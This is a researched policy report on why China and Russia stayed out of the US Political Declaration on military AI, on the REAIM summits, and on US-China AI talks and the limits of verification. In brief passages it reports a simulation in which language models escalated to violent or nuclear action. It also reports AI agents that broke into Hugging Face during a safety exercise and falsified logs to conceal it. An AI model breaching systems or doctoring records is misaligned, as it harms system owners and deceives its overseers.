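# China and Russia outside the US-led declarations on military AI, and US-China talks on AI safety

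## Background: military AI and the agreements states make about it

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to find targets, steer drones, plan operations and sort intelligence. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets on their own, at the UN for more than a decade. Since 2023 they have also tried to agree on principles for military AI as a whole. In February 2023 the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy (the Political Declaration), a text on good practice. States that endorse it support it publicly but take on no legal duty. By November 2023, 47 states had endorsed it (Vergun, 2023, *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries*), but China and Russia had not.

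China and Russia also take part in the UN discussions in Geneva on autonomous weapons. China has taken part in the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), a separate series that began in The Hague in 2023. China and the United States also talk directly, through contacts between their armed forces and through a government dialogue on AI agreed in September 2026.

### Four uses of AI

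Military AI covers more than weapons. *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Steene and Jenks, 2023) includes even payroll and recruiting software under the term. Diplomats focus mainly on four uses.

Once someone has activated an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets without further human action. Some analysts cite the Israeli Harpy, a drone that circles over an area and dives on enemy radars. Its manufacturer describes it as fully autonomous, and China bought it in 1994. States have no agreed definition of such weapons, and US policy does not prohibit them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). US policy instead requires human judgment over the use of force. According to a March brief by the Congressional Research Service (2026), this means that a person must assess the surroundings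 and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate on its own. A promise to keep humans involved can therefore cover very different practices. The US rule may have changed since then. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that a presidential memorandum on 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive on autonomy in weapons within 90 days.

A decision-support system analyses data or recommends an action, and a person decides. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes software from defence contractors that assigns tasks to drones and proposes a "kill chain", the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. The person in charge may trust the software too much and approve its proposals without thinking, which Steene and Jenks call automation bias. CSIS argues that software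 which combines sensor feeds, selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system. If states accepted this, rules on autonomous weapons would cover such software as well as drones and missiles.

Nuclear command and control consists of the people, procedures and systems through which a state monitors, orders and uses its nuclear weapons. AI can be used in it well before any launch decision. Joint All-Domain Command and Control is a Pentagon plan to link sensors and commanders across all US forces, with AI sorting the incoming information. Fujimoto and Benz report that one of the plan's five priorities is to integrate nuclear command, control and communications into it. This would not let a machine decide on a launch, but software could still affect what a commander sees with only minutes to act.

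Fujimoto and Benz also cite a 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues, in which five off-the-shelf language models played national decision-makers. The models could negotiate trade deals, send messages, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons. They chose peaceful actions more often than escalation, but all five showed statistically significant escalation at the start, and most produced rare cases of violent or nuclear escalation. These were simulations with models that are now several generations old, so they illustrate a worry but are weak evidence about real command systems.

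A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level of its time. Companies build these models for customers of every kind, and the same model can write software, draft a plan or break into a computer network. The April version of the Congressional Research Service's (2026) brief on the AI company Anthropic lists intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations among the defence applications. Frontier models can also create danger without any military involvement. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, relays a Reuters report that nearly 700 autonomous agents running on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, an online platform for AI models, during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. A government that found such agents in its own networks could easily mistake them for a foreign attack.

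### Which officials deal with them

Armed forces own autonomous weapons, nuclear command networks and most of the decision-support systems at issue. Defence and arms-control officials usually handle policy on all three, because laws and institutions for restraining armed forces already exist. For instance, the State Department's Bureau of Arms Control, Verification and Compliance issued the Political Declaration, according to the law-journal note *United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence*.

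Private companies develop frontier models. Paul Triolo, a specialist on China and technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that Washington and Beijing must each require their own companies to report serious incidents before the two governments can warn each other about them. Governments can also test models before release or restrict exports of advanced chips. Technology, economic and security officials hold those powers. Accordingly, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent presented the US-China AI dialogue to an audience in New York on 10 November 2026, The Straits Times reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

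This division of labour is only a habit, and ten days later Bessent also announced an understanding between Presidents Trump and Xi that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. But the division still limits what each set of talks can deliver, because a Treasury team cannot open a missile base to inspectors and an arms-control bureau cannot order a company to report an accident.

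### From declaration to treaty

A political declaration is not legally binding and is the loosest of the usual ways governments commit themselves. Steene and Jenks, one of whom helped to develop the US declaration, stress that it neither changes existing legal obligations nor adds new ones. Endorsing states undertake to publish "appropriate information" about what they have done, so outsiders can judge compliance only from what each government chooses to reveal. A state can leave by saying so or by ignoring the text, and it risks only its reputation. The text is also easy to revise. The United States launched the declaration on 16 February 2023 and had released a new version by 9 November, the date given in *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* (2023), an entry in AGORA, an online collection of AI policies.

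Leaders' statements can be even looser, because each government may publish its own account of a meeting (a readout). After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Bessent spoke of human involvement in military decisions. China's state news agency Xinhua reported that Xi spoke more generally of keeping AI "under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

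A confidence-building measure lowers the risk of misreading or accident through openness and contact, without limiting the weapons themselves. Examples include a telephone link between two armed forces and the US-China channel for warning of serious AI incidents, agreed in September 2026. Such a measure binds only the governments that set it up, usually through a political promise to do one specific thing. Each side can tell whether the other is complying by whether it answers the telephone, but it cannot see an incident that the other keeps quiet about. Withdrawing generally breaks no law, but a state that withdraws loses the warnings it would have received and a way to explain itself in a crisis.

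A treaty with verification legally binds every state that ratifies it and lets the parties check one another's compliance through means such as inspections and data exchanges. New START, for example, limited US and Russian nuclear warheads until it expired in February 2026. A state that wants to leave such a treaty early must normally give formal notice. After leaving, it can no longer inspect the other side, which is no longer bound by the treaty's limits.

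Some treaties, such as the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans germ weapons, have no formal verification. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes the convention as notoriously violated. States cannot know from a legal duty alone what the other parties to a treaty are doing.

### Decision by consensus

The main UN talks on autonomous weapons take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which 128 countries have ratified. Countries decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement, and any text that passes is likely to contain only the minimum they all accept, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

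Any state can use its veto at every stage, because opening negotiations, settling the wording and adopting the result all require consensus. From 2023 the CCW's expert group worked under a mandate, published by UNODA, the UN disarmament office, to formulate elements of an instrument "by consensus" and "without prejudging its nature". The experts therefore could not assume that they were preparing a treaty. In November 2026 the member states gave the group two more years, but only after replacing the word "negotiate" with "elaborate". Løvold (2026), whose organisation campaigns for binding rules, writes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia had refused to accept "negotiate".

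The UN General Assembly, by contrast, can act by majority vote. In October 2026 its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution in which 163 states called for negotiations. The International Committee of the Red Cross cited that figure in a statement carried in Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Such a resolution is not a treaty, but states that want a treaty can negotiate one in another forum with different voting rules. Human Rights Watch (2022) recommends this approach, with majority votes on procedure and substance and a firm deadline so that the law can keep up with the technology.

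A treaty binds only the states that join it. A military power can block a text that requires consensus, or stay out of a treaty adopted by majority vote and keep its weapons. The choice between the two methods depends largely on whether a strong treaty without the main military powers would do more good than a weak one that includes them.

### Why software is hard to verify

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that verification should make it "difficult to lie without getting caught". A state that wanted to lie would have money and skilled people to help it do so.

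Missiles have physical features that inspectors can measure. Satellites can photograph launch sites, and instruments can detect differences that aren't visible. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, a Cold War agreement that eliminated a whole class of missiles, inspectors had to distinguish the SS-20, which the treaty banned, from the SS-25, which it allowed. The two looked identical from outside but carried different warhead configurations. Fujimoto and Benz recount that experts developed a detector that told the missiles apart by their neutron emissions without much disturbance to the base. Specialists from either side could check the reading against an objective standard.

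Limits on military software are harder to verify than limits on physical weapons. A treaty might allow drones that wait for a person to confirm each strike and ban drones that do not. Both kinds could have the same airframe, camera and explosive charge, and differ only in one software setting. An inspector who found the permitted setting would not know whether someone changed it the next day. Inspectors also could not count copies of the banned version, because making a copy takes seconds and requires no factory.

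Reading the program may not help either, because much modern AI consists of neural networks, whose behaviour depends on vast numbers of values set in training rather than by a programmer. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to break these networks down into parts that people can understand. Fujimoto and Benz judge that these methods cannot yet produce conclusive evidence that AI experts everywhere would accept.

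Inspection would also reveal secrets. An inspector with full access to a targeting system would learn how it works and how to fool it, and a government that expected to fight the inspector's country would be unlikely to agree to that. Commercial developers have a similar objection because, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, they often treat their models' architecture as highly sensitive.

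Hardware offers a partial way round the difficulty of verification, because frontier models need large amounts of computing power, and the chips and data centres that supply it are physical objects. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* cites Sastry and colleagues, who see promise in checks on computing power. Such checks suit rules about training very large models, but would do much less about a small program on a drone. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* adds that weak checks can be useful in combination, so an agreement need not wait for a perfect one.

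Fujimoto and Benz, who work at a US national laboratory, suggest that it may be too early for AI arms control because countries are still working out what they want from the technology. They point to confidence-building measures as the other Cold War tool. They also concede that the comparison with nuclear weapons has limits. Governments led the development of nuclear weapons over decades, whereas private companies drive AI, and the technology may change before negotiators finish a text.

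### The cases by date

| Date | Case | Event |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Political Declaration | The United States launches the text, and revises it in November 2023. |
| February 2023 to February 2026 | China at the REAIM summits | States meet in The Hague, Seoul and A Coruña. |
| Late 2023 | US-China military channels | The two armed forces begin to restore contacts cut in 2022. |
| May 2024 | Geneva talks | US and Chinese officials meet to discuss AI risks. |
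| November 2024 | Leaders' statements | Presidents Biden and Xi affirm in Lima that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. |
| September 2026 | AI dialogue and incident channel | Presidents Trump and Xi agree on both at their Washington summit. |
| 10 November 2026 | Proposals for going further | Bessent says that he expects the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. |
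| 19 November 2026 | Leaders' statements | Trump and Xi discuss human control of AI in Shenzhen. |
| 21 November 2026 | Russia at the UN | CCW states agree to "elaborate" an instrument on autonomous weapons over two years. |

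## The US declaration of 2023 and what joining it means

### Launch in The Hague

The US State Department launched the Political Declaration on 16 February 2023 in The Hague, at the first REAIM summit, which the Netherlands and South Korea hosted. *Rules of Engagement*, an article from Penn Global at the University of Pennsylvania, names Michael Horowitz as the declaration's author. Horowitz is a political scientist at the university who was then on loan to the Pentagon. Steene and Jenks credit a larger group of Defense and State Department officials, along with allies.

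Much of the declaration's content came from existing Pentagon policy. The law-journal note *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023) traces the approach to the Pentagon's 2018 AI strategy, its five ethical principles of 2020 and its directive on autonomy in weapons, which it had updated three weeks before the summit. Bonnie Jenkins, the under secretary of state who presented the declaration, called the US approach "responsible speed", meaning that armed forces should gain the benefits of AI while acting safely and within the law of war.

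The US government preferred guidance of this kind to a treaty on autonomous weapons, and supporters of a treaty objected. An official of the campaign group Stop Killer Robots called the declaration "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years". The Arms Control Association, a US research group, was milder. Its *U.S. Plan for "Responsible Military Use of AI" Constructive but Inadequate* (2023) described the declaration as a positive signal but an inadequate response to the risks.

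Some press reports wrongly say that China endorsed the declaration. The mistake probably comes from confusing it with the summit's own "call to action", which 57 governments, including China, supported. A Reuters story, which Lincoln Daily News ran as *U.S., China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military AI*, covers both texts, and someone who read only the headline could easily think they were the same.

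According to the law-journal note, the State Department had not announced any endorsing states by the end of October 2023, more than eight months after the United States issued the declaration. Vice President Kamala Harris announced 32 on 1 November, and the State Department released a revised text that month.

### The ten measures

The November text, which Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs has published as *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, contains ten measures, lettered A to J. They apply to everything from weapons to office software.

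Under measure A, states should ensure that their armed forces adopt and implement the principles. Steene and Jenks read this as calling for work inside defence ministries as well as a diplomatic statement.

Under Measure B, governments should take steps such as legal reviews, in which lawyers check whether forces can use a system lawfully. Steene and Jenks mention training and ways to report violations as other suitable steps. Under the measure, governments should also consider how AI could help to protect civilians.

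Measure C calls for senior officials to oversee the development and deployment of systems with "high-consequence applications", including weapons. Horowitz described the American review process in CSIS's *The State of DOD AI and Autonomy Policy* (2024), the transcript of a public interview. Several under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff had to approve an autonomous weapon before development and again before fielding. Some kinds were exempt, such as systems that defend a base against many missiles at once.

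Under Measure D, states should take "proactive steps" to minimise unintended bias. The word "unintended" matters because armed forces sometimes want a bias. Steene and Jenks give the example of software that screens personnel for promotion and deliberately favours a particular career field, such as air defence. They add that nobody could eliminate unintended bias completely, so the standard is to minimise it.

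Under measure E, the people who develop, deploy and use military AI should take appropriate care. Under measure F, a state's own defence personnel should be able to understand and audit the methods, data and documentation behind a system. Steene and Jenks stress that this gives no access to anyone outside that state's defence establishment. A foreign government therefore learns nothing from such an audit unless the state chooses to share it.

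Measure G calls for training users and the officers who approve a system's use, so that they understand its limits and do not simply accept its recommendations. Measure H calls for each system to have explicit, well-defined uses. According to Steene and Jenks, a clear purpose makes unintended results less likely and the system easier to test.

Under measure I, testing should be "appropriate and rigorous" throughout a system's life. For systems that keep learning after deployment, states should check that critical safety features have not degraded, for example through monitoring. Measure J calls for safeguards against failure, such as the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. Steene and Jenks compare this to the automatic self-destruct systems on space rockets, which react much faster than a person could.

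None of the ten measures bans a weapon, limits the number of weapons or requires a person to approve each strike. Most of the demanding measures include the word "appropriate", and each government decides for itself what is appropriate.

### What changed between February and November

A Korean blogger, gino's (2023), posted the full February text in *책임 있는 군사용 인공지능에 관한 헤이그 정치 선언(0216)* the day after the launch. The second of its twelve practices was that states should maintain "human control and involvement" for all actions critical to informing and executing decisions to use nuclear weapons. The November text omits this clause and does not mention nuclear weapons anywhere else.

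In *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism*, Depp (2024) writes that many of the signatories were reluctant to agree to limits on nuclear weapons because they felt that this would legitimise the weapons. Depp is an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, so this explanation is not official, but it fits the list of endorsers, nearly all of which have no nuclear weapons.

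US policy on this point did not change when the text did. The Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review already contained the commitment, as did a joint statement with Britain and France. In spring 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department arms-control official, said that Washington would welcome a similar statement from China and Russia, according to a report on the news platform Nordot. Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024) reports that similar wording returned that September in the outcome document of the Seoul summit, which China did not sign. Since November 2023, states have been able to endorse the Political Declaration without promising anything about their nuclear forces, so an objection to the nuclear clause cannot explain why China and Russia have stayed out since then.

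Two other passages in the February text are missing from the November one. The February practice on care included "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase from US policy on autonomous weapons. The corresponding November measure mentions only appropriate care, although the measure on training still refers to users' "context-informed judgments". The February text also committed endorsers to discuss how the practices should apply to their exports of military AI, but the November text does not mention exports.

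Some of the remaining wording became softer. In the February text, senior officials were to oversee "all" systems with high-consequence applications, but the November text drops the word "all". The February text also called on states to build systems that they could disengage or deactivate, which the November text mentions only as an example of a suitable safeguard.

Other changes made the text stronger. The revision added a warning about automation bias and a passage on using AI to protect civilians. Developers' methods now have to be transparent to defence personnel as well as auditable. Depp also writes that the revision dropped the commitment to further talks, but the official November text still includes it. The wording changed from saying that states "should" continue discussions in February to saying that endorsing states "will" continue them in November.

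Depp considers most of the changes minor or improvements, and sees only the removal of the nuclear clause as a serious loss. In substance, that seems right. Through the revision, the United States turned a statement of its own policy into a text with dozens of supporters.

### Who has endorsed it, and what they do next

The number of endorsing countries rose quickly at first. On 13 November 2023 the State Department announced that 45 countries had joined the United States, Wang reports in *US-led AI declaration on responsible military use sees 45 countries join*. In January 2024 Horowitz put the total at 51, including the United States. It had reached 54 by the first meeting of endorsers that March, according to *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024), a summary by the law firm Akin Gump. The last dated figure from the State Department's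 list, cited by Penn Global, is 58 on 27 November 2024.

| Date | Endorsing states | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| End of October 2023 | None announced besides the United States | *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* |
| 1 November 2023 | 32 | Steene and Jenks |
| 13 November 2023 | 46, including the United States | Wang |
| 9 January 2024 | 51, including the United States | CSIS |
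| 19–20 March 2024 | 54 | Akin Gump |
| 27 November 2024 | 58 | Penn Global |

Outlets give slightly different counts of signatories for the same weeks. Depp, for example, counts 31 original signatories, perhaps because he leaves out the United States. Only four states joined in the eight months after the March meeting, so growth had slowed long before the government in Washington changed in January 2025.

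The endorsers include most close US allies, but also Austria, Singapore, Libya and Malawi. Ukraine had joined by March 2024 and Israel by November 2024. China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, India and most Arab states had not joined as of March 2024, according to the trade publication Breaking Defense. Depp noted that Norway, a NATO member, was also missing, as was the Philippines, where the United States hoped to base autonomous systems.

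Endorsing states undertake to implement the measures, publish information about their implementation, support other efforts towards responsible use, keep talking to one another, and promote the measures to the rest of the world. They may also refine the measures or add new ones.

The first plenary took place behind closed doors at the University of Maryland on 19 and 20 March 2024. Akin Gump counts 161 participants from 60 countries. They planned three working groups, chaired by Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States. A State Department official told Breaking Defense that Washington wanted the plenary to be held annually, with a different endorsing state as host each time. Between plenaries, smaller groups would hold workshops, exchanges and war games and report back. The official expected countries with little military AI to learn from those with more, but the programme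 does not include any way for states to check on one another.

### US policy since 2025 and the Autonomous Warfare Command

It is unclear whether the second Trump administration still stands by the declaration, since it could let the commitment lapse without an announcement. The closest evidence is indirect and comes from February 2026, when the United States declined to endorse the outcome document of the REAIM summit in A Coruña after endorsing those of the two earlier summits. Like the declaration, the 2026 document was non-binding, and its 20 principles covered some of the same subjects, including testing, training and clear chains of command, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026).

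Meanwhile, the Pentagon has sharply increased its planned spending on autonomous weapons. Inside Government Contracts' *The Pentagon's New Sub-Unified Command for Autonomous Warfare* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's 2027 budget request included about $54 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which had previously received roughly $226 million. In April 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Congress that he would soon announce a "sub-unified" command for autonomous warfare, which would sit beneath an existing major command.

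On 30 September he announced something bigger. The Autonomous Warfare Command will have a four-star commander and powers similar to those of a military service, according to Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). It does not exist yet, and Trevithick (2026), in *Vision For New Autonomous Warfare Command Laid Out By Pentagon*, gives late 2027 as the planned start. Until then an interim effort called Project Agincourt will bring soldiers, engineers and companies together to develop systems quickly. It will also move purchasing decisions and money closer to front-line units. The Pentagon will try out autonomous systems in realistic exercises and, when possible, in combat. (US Southern Command set up a body with a similar name in April 2026, which is a separate organisation.)

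The size of this programme does not conflict with the declaration, which sets no limit on how many autonomous weapons a state may have or how autonomous they may be. According to a US fact sheet that Steene and Jenks reproduce, one of the declaration's goals is to preserve states' ability to develop and use military AI. Hegseth's plan for new careers in autonomous warfare could also help with training under measure G.

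The plan to test weapons in combat is harder to reconcile with the text. Measure I covers a system's whole life, so it allows for checks during combat, which may be useful, but these could not reasonably replace earlier testing. Hegseth complained that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it", and testing and review are part of what makes a process slow. Rapid change also makes measure H harder to meet, because a unit that adapts a drone every few weeks may soon use it for something its designers never tested.

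Measure C calls for senior officials to oversee high-consequence systems, which may conflict with Hegseth's wish to move decisions closer to the front. The two are compatible if he means only purchasing decisions and the Pentagon keeps its high-level review of new autonomous weapons. That review is based on the directive that President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update in June 2026, so the review may have changed.

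The command's announced plans fit the terms of the declaration, although their emphasis on speed goes against its spirit. A firmer judgment would require knowing how the Pentagon tests and approves particular weapons.

### Why refuse a text that costs so little?

The declaration's terms make the refusal of China and Russia puzzling:

1. The declaration creates no legal duty, and nobody verifies whether endorsing states comply.
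2. A state can therefore endorse it and go on building the weapons it wants, so joining costs little military freedom.
3. If joining costs little military freedom, fear of losing that freedom cannot by itself explain a refusal.

The behaviour of states at war supports the second premise. Ukraine was already experimenting with AI-guided attack drones when Breaking Defense listed it among the endorsers. Israel joined later that year, and the same article mentions its Gospel system, which uses AI to help designate targets. Neither government seems to have thought that signing would restrict its forces in wartime.

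Other observers do see a constraint. Analysts whom Wang cites thought that China was more interested in multilateral discussions than in agreeing to limit its military options. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, made a more general argument at A Coruña in February 2026, telling Reuters that governments face a "prisoner's dilemma" because they want responsible restrictions but do not want to limit themselves relative to their adversaries.

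To see how far this argument applies, suppose two rival states, A and B, each decide whether to restrain their military AI or race ahead. The invented numbers below show how much each state values each outcome, with A's value first.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B restrains, A does better by racing (4 rather than 3). If B races, A still does better by racing (1 rather than 0). The same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each, although both would have preferred the 3 they would get from mutual restraint. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and it explains well why rivals do not slow down.

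It does not explain why a state would refuse to sign a non-binding text. Suppose that A can also endorse a declaration in favour of restraint. Let g be the goodwill it gains, k the political cost of endorsing, p the chance that others catch it breaking its word and h the harm to its reputation if they do. If A intends to race either way, endorsing changes its result by

g − k − (p × h).

Without verification, p is small. If g is 0.5, k is 0, p is 0.1 and h is 1, A gains 0.4 by endorsing, whatever B does. Both states do best to sign the declaration and race anyway. If B naively restrained itself because A had signed, A would gain even more. The prisoner's dilemma on its own therefore predicts that states will sign insincerely, but China and Russia have refused to sign.

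A refuses to endorse only if doing so causes it more political harm. If k rises to 1 and the other numbers stay the same, endorsing leaves A worse off by 0.6, so it stays out. Its weapons programme is the same whether it endorses or not.

The second premise faces two good objections. The first is that a government may expect its officers to take the text seriously, as measure A requires. Endorsing then moves state A from racing to restraint, and it loses 1 point whatever state B does, which is more than the 0.5 it gains in goodwill. Even measures that any competent army would want, such as thorough testing, take time, which matters to a state that thinks it is behind. But a government that controls its armed forces closely could endorse the text and tell its officers to carry on as before.

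The second objection is a fear of being constrained by later rules. US officials described the declaration as the "beginning of a process" that would lead to strong international norms, and endorsers may add new measures. A state that expects the rules to tighten may find it easier to stay out now than to leave later.

The declaration also gives China and Russia a political reason not to join. Endorsing states undertake to promote its measures to the rest of the world, so China or Russia would be promoting rules that Washington drafted, some of them taken from Pentagon policy with little change. Steene and Jenks acknowledge, for instance, that the measure on bias is adapted from one of the Pentagon's ethical principles. Depp describes the declaration as "a positive American vision" of AI regulation and writes that the United States needed someone "in its camp". A rival government could reasonably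 conclude that its signature would count as support for American leadership.

China and Russia would also gain little by joining. American goodwill matters a great deal to Ukraine and Israel, which depend on US military support. It matters much less to China and Russia, which cannot expect the United States to relax sanctions or export controls in exchange for a signature. Joining would not secure more American restraint either, because the United States had already adopted most of these practices for itself. When a state has almost nothing to gain from joining, even a modest political drawback is enough to explain a refusal.

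Still, rivalry with Washington does not fully explain why states avoid such texts. India, which is not an adversary of the United States, also stayed out. At A Coruña, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed a non-binding document that was not an American initiative, and the United States was among those that declined. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, told Reuters that some governments were uncomfortable with endorsing more concrete policies. Several delegates also blamed tension between the United States and Europe. Governments evidently attach some weight to non-binding texts, which counts against assuming that endorsing one has no consequences.

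If China objects mainly to American authorship, it should be more willing to endorse similar principles from another sponsor. It did so in The Hague, where it supported the summit's call to action but not the American declaration. However, the call was also vaguer. It invited states to develop their own frameworks and principles, while the declaration listed specific practices. China may therefore have objected to American authorship, to detailed commitments, or to both. The organisers did not invite Russia, so its response to the two documents can't be compared in the same way.

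## China at the military AI summits, 2023 to 2026

China supported the call to action in The Hague and attended the next two REAIM summits. At both, it said it wanted a "prudent and responsible" approach to military AI, but it endorsed neither the Seoul blueprint of 2024 nor the A Coruña declaration of February 2026. These decisions help show whether China had stayed out of the US declaration because of who wrote it or because of how detailed it was.

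### The Hague, February 2023

The Dutch foreign and defence ministries organised the first summit. About 2,000 delegates from governments, companies, universities and campaign groups attended, according to the Government of the Netherlands (2023). The REAIM (2023) call to action has 25 points. In the first 16, the participants mostly acknowledge opportunities and risks, and admit that they cannot fully foresee how AI will affect warfare. In the other nine, they invite states to train people, exchange good practice and write national strategies for responsible military AI.

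A government could support all 25 points in the text without changing anything it was doing. The firmest promise is to work to ensure that humans "remain responsible and accountable for decisions". The text does not mention nuclear or autonomous weapons. Human rights experts criticised it for ignoring drones that could kill without human intervention, according to Reuters' *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence*. The participants acknowledged that a state that adopts AI too slowly may be at a military disadvantage.

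Counts of the supporters range from 57 to more than 60. Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* gives the lower figure and notes that the supporters included every permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia. Courthouse News reported that twenty other states at the meeting had not signed by the final day. Reuters reported that China signed but also recommended working through the UN.

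Some Chinese scholars were suspicious of the summit. A month later, Zhu and Su (2023) argued in *人工智能全球安全治理的发展态势与新动向* (roughly, "Trends in the global governance of AI security") that developed countries use non-binding "soft rules" to secure their own advantages and form "small circles" that exclude China. The Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing published the paper. Zhu and Su noticed that speakers in The Hague wanted to regulate how armed forces behave rather than which weapons they own. They suggested that technologically strong states might want to secure their lead before accepting limits on equipment.

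They also responded to a Pentagon official who had complained that China and Russia had not explained publicly how they keep military AI safe. They wrote that the United States has more technology and more battlefield experience, so it naturally writes its policies sooner than other countries, including its allies. In their view, Washington was presenting itself as a model of "responsible AI" to gain influence over the rules.

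### Seoul, September 2024

South Korea hosted the second summit on 9 and 10 September 2024, together with the Netherlands, Singapore, Kenya and Britain. Participants came from 96 countries and regions, according to CISS (2024), which brought a group of Chinese experts. DW's *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use* (2024) reports that about 60 countries endorsed the outcome, while some 30, including China, sent a government representative but did not endorse it. The organisers had not invited Russia.

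The REAIM (2024) blueprint has only 20 points but is more specific than the call to action. It lists uses of AI that deserve particular attention, such as AI-enabled weapons, cyber operations and decision-support systems for combat. Endorsing states agreed that people should keep "appropriate" involvement in military AI, including judgment and control over the use of force. They encouraged legal reviews and confidence-building measures, and committed to further talks on testing, oversight and training, but not to adopting any particular test or procedure.

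Three other passages were new and could have troubled China:

- Point 5 stresses that people must stay in control of every step that is critical to informing or carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons.
- Point 6 calls for strong controls to stop "irresponsible actors" from acquiring and misusing military AI, without saying who these actors are.
- Point 19 lists the Political Declaration among the initiatives that endorsing states acknowledge, next to the CCW talks and other UN discussions.

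The Chinese government gave no public reason for its decision at the time. The day after the summit, a Chinese television station asked the foreign ministry about China's attendance. According to the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on September 11, 2024* (2024), Mao replied that China had sent a delegation "upon invitation", that other parties had recognised its principles, and that it would remain "open and constructive". She did not mention the blueprint, and nobody at the press conference asked why China had not endorsed it.

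### A Coruña, February 2026

Spain hosted the third summit on 4 and 5 February 2026. The outcome document, *Pathways to Action*, has 28 numbered paragraphs. The first seven give background, and the other 21 contain recommendations, which Reuters counted as 20 principles. REAIM (2026) presents them as a way to put the principles of the first two summits into practice.

Many of the new recommendations concern the daily work of a defence ministry. Under these, governments should appoint a senior official for responsible AI, keep audit trails, set up ways to report incidents, test each system for defined uses, and train operators before they use a system in the field. Decision-support systems should support human judgment, not replace it, although the degree of human involvement can vary with the situation.

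The document also describes confidence-building measures in more detail than the blueprint does. States could share information about their oversight and methods of legal review, visit one another's facilities and consider arrangements for communicating in a crisis. All the measures are voluntary, and several apply only where "consistent with national security".

The A Coruña text omits the nuclear clause, the passage on "irresponsible actors" and the reference to the Political Declaration. However, states that endorse it accept that the time has come to carry out the principles in the earlier documents, including the Seoul blueprint. A government that disliked the nuclear clause could therefore object that endorsing the A Coruña text would indirectly endorse the clause.

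The initial 35 endorsements have since grown to 45, according to the undated list in Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026). Neither China nor the United States is on it. (The Reuters report in Dawn wrongly implies that China had also stayed out of the text in The Hague.)

Li Chijiang, a deputy head of arms control at China's foreign ministry, led the Chinese delegation. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* has an English translation of the ministry's readout, in which Li explained China's concept of "human-centered military artificial intelligence". He asked states to give up the "obsession with absolute military advantage", keep weapons under human control and support the UN's role. He also said China would continue to bring AI into its armed forces, refrain from an AI arms race and keep its policy transparent.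 The readout gives no reason for China staying out of the declaration.

China took part in the discussions. CISS's *Xiao Qian Invited to Attend the Third REAIM Summit* (2026) reports that Xiao, the centre's deputy director, joined a panel on confidence-building measures with an American researcher and a retired Indian general. She presented results from the centre's unofficial US-China dialogue on AI and security.

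### China's stated position

China had published its views on military AI before the first summit. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021), which China submitted to a CCW conference that December, covers eight areas, from strategy to international cooperation. In it, China says that weapons must be under human control, that states should make efforts to ensure that people can suspend them at any time, and that humans bear the final responsibility. China also says that states should train operators, comply with the law of war and avoid prematurely using technologies that might have serious consequences.

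Much of this overlaps with the American declaration and all three summit texts. But China also asks major powers not to seek absolute military advantage, and it opposes "drawing ideological lines" and barriers to scientific exchange. With these points, China is responding to American policy more than to any particular weapon.

*Behind Beijng's proposal to regulate military applications of AI*, from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, interprets the paper as an attempt by Beijing to look like a responsible power. Zhu and Su made almost the same accusation against Washington. Both may be right, but a government can want a good reputation and still believe in the principles it promotes.

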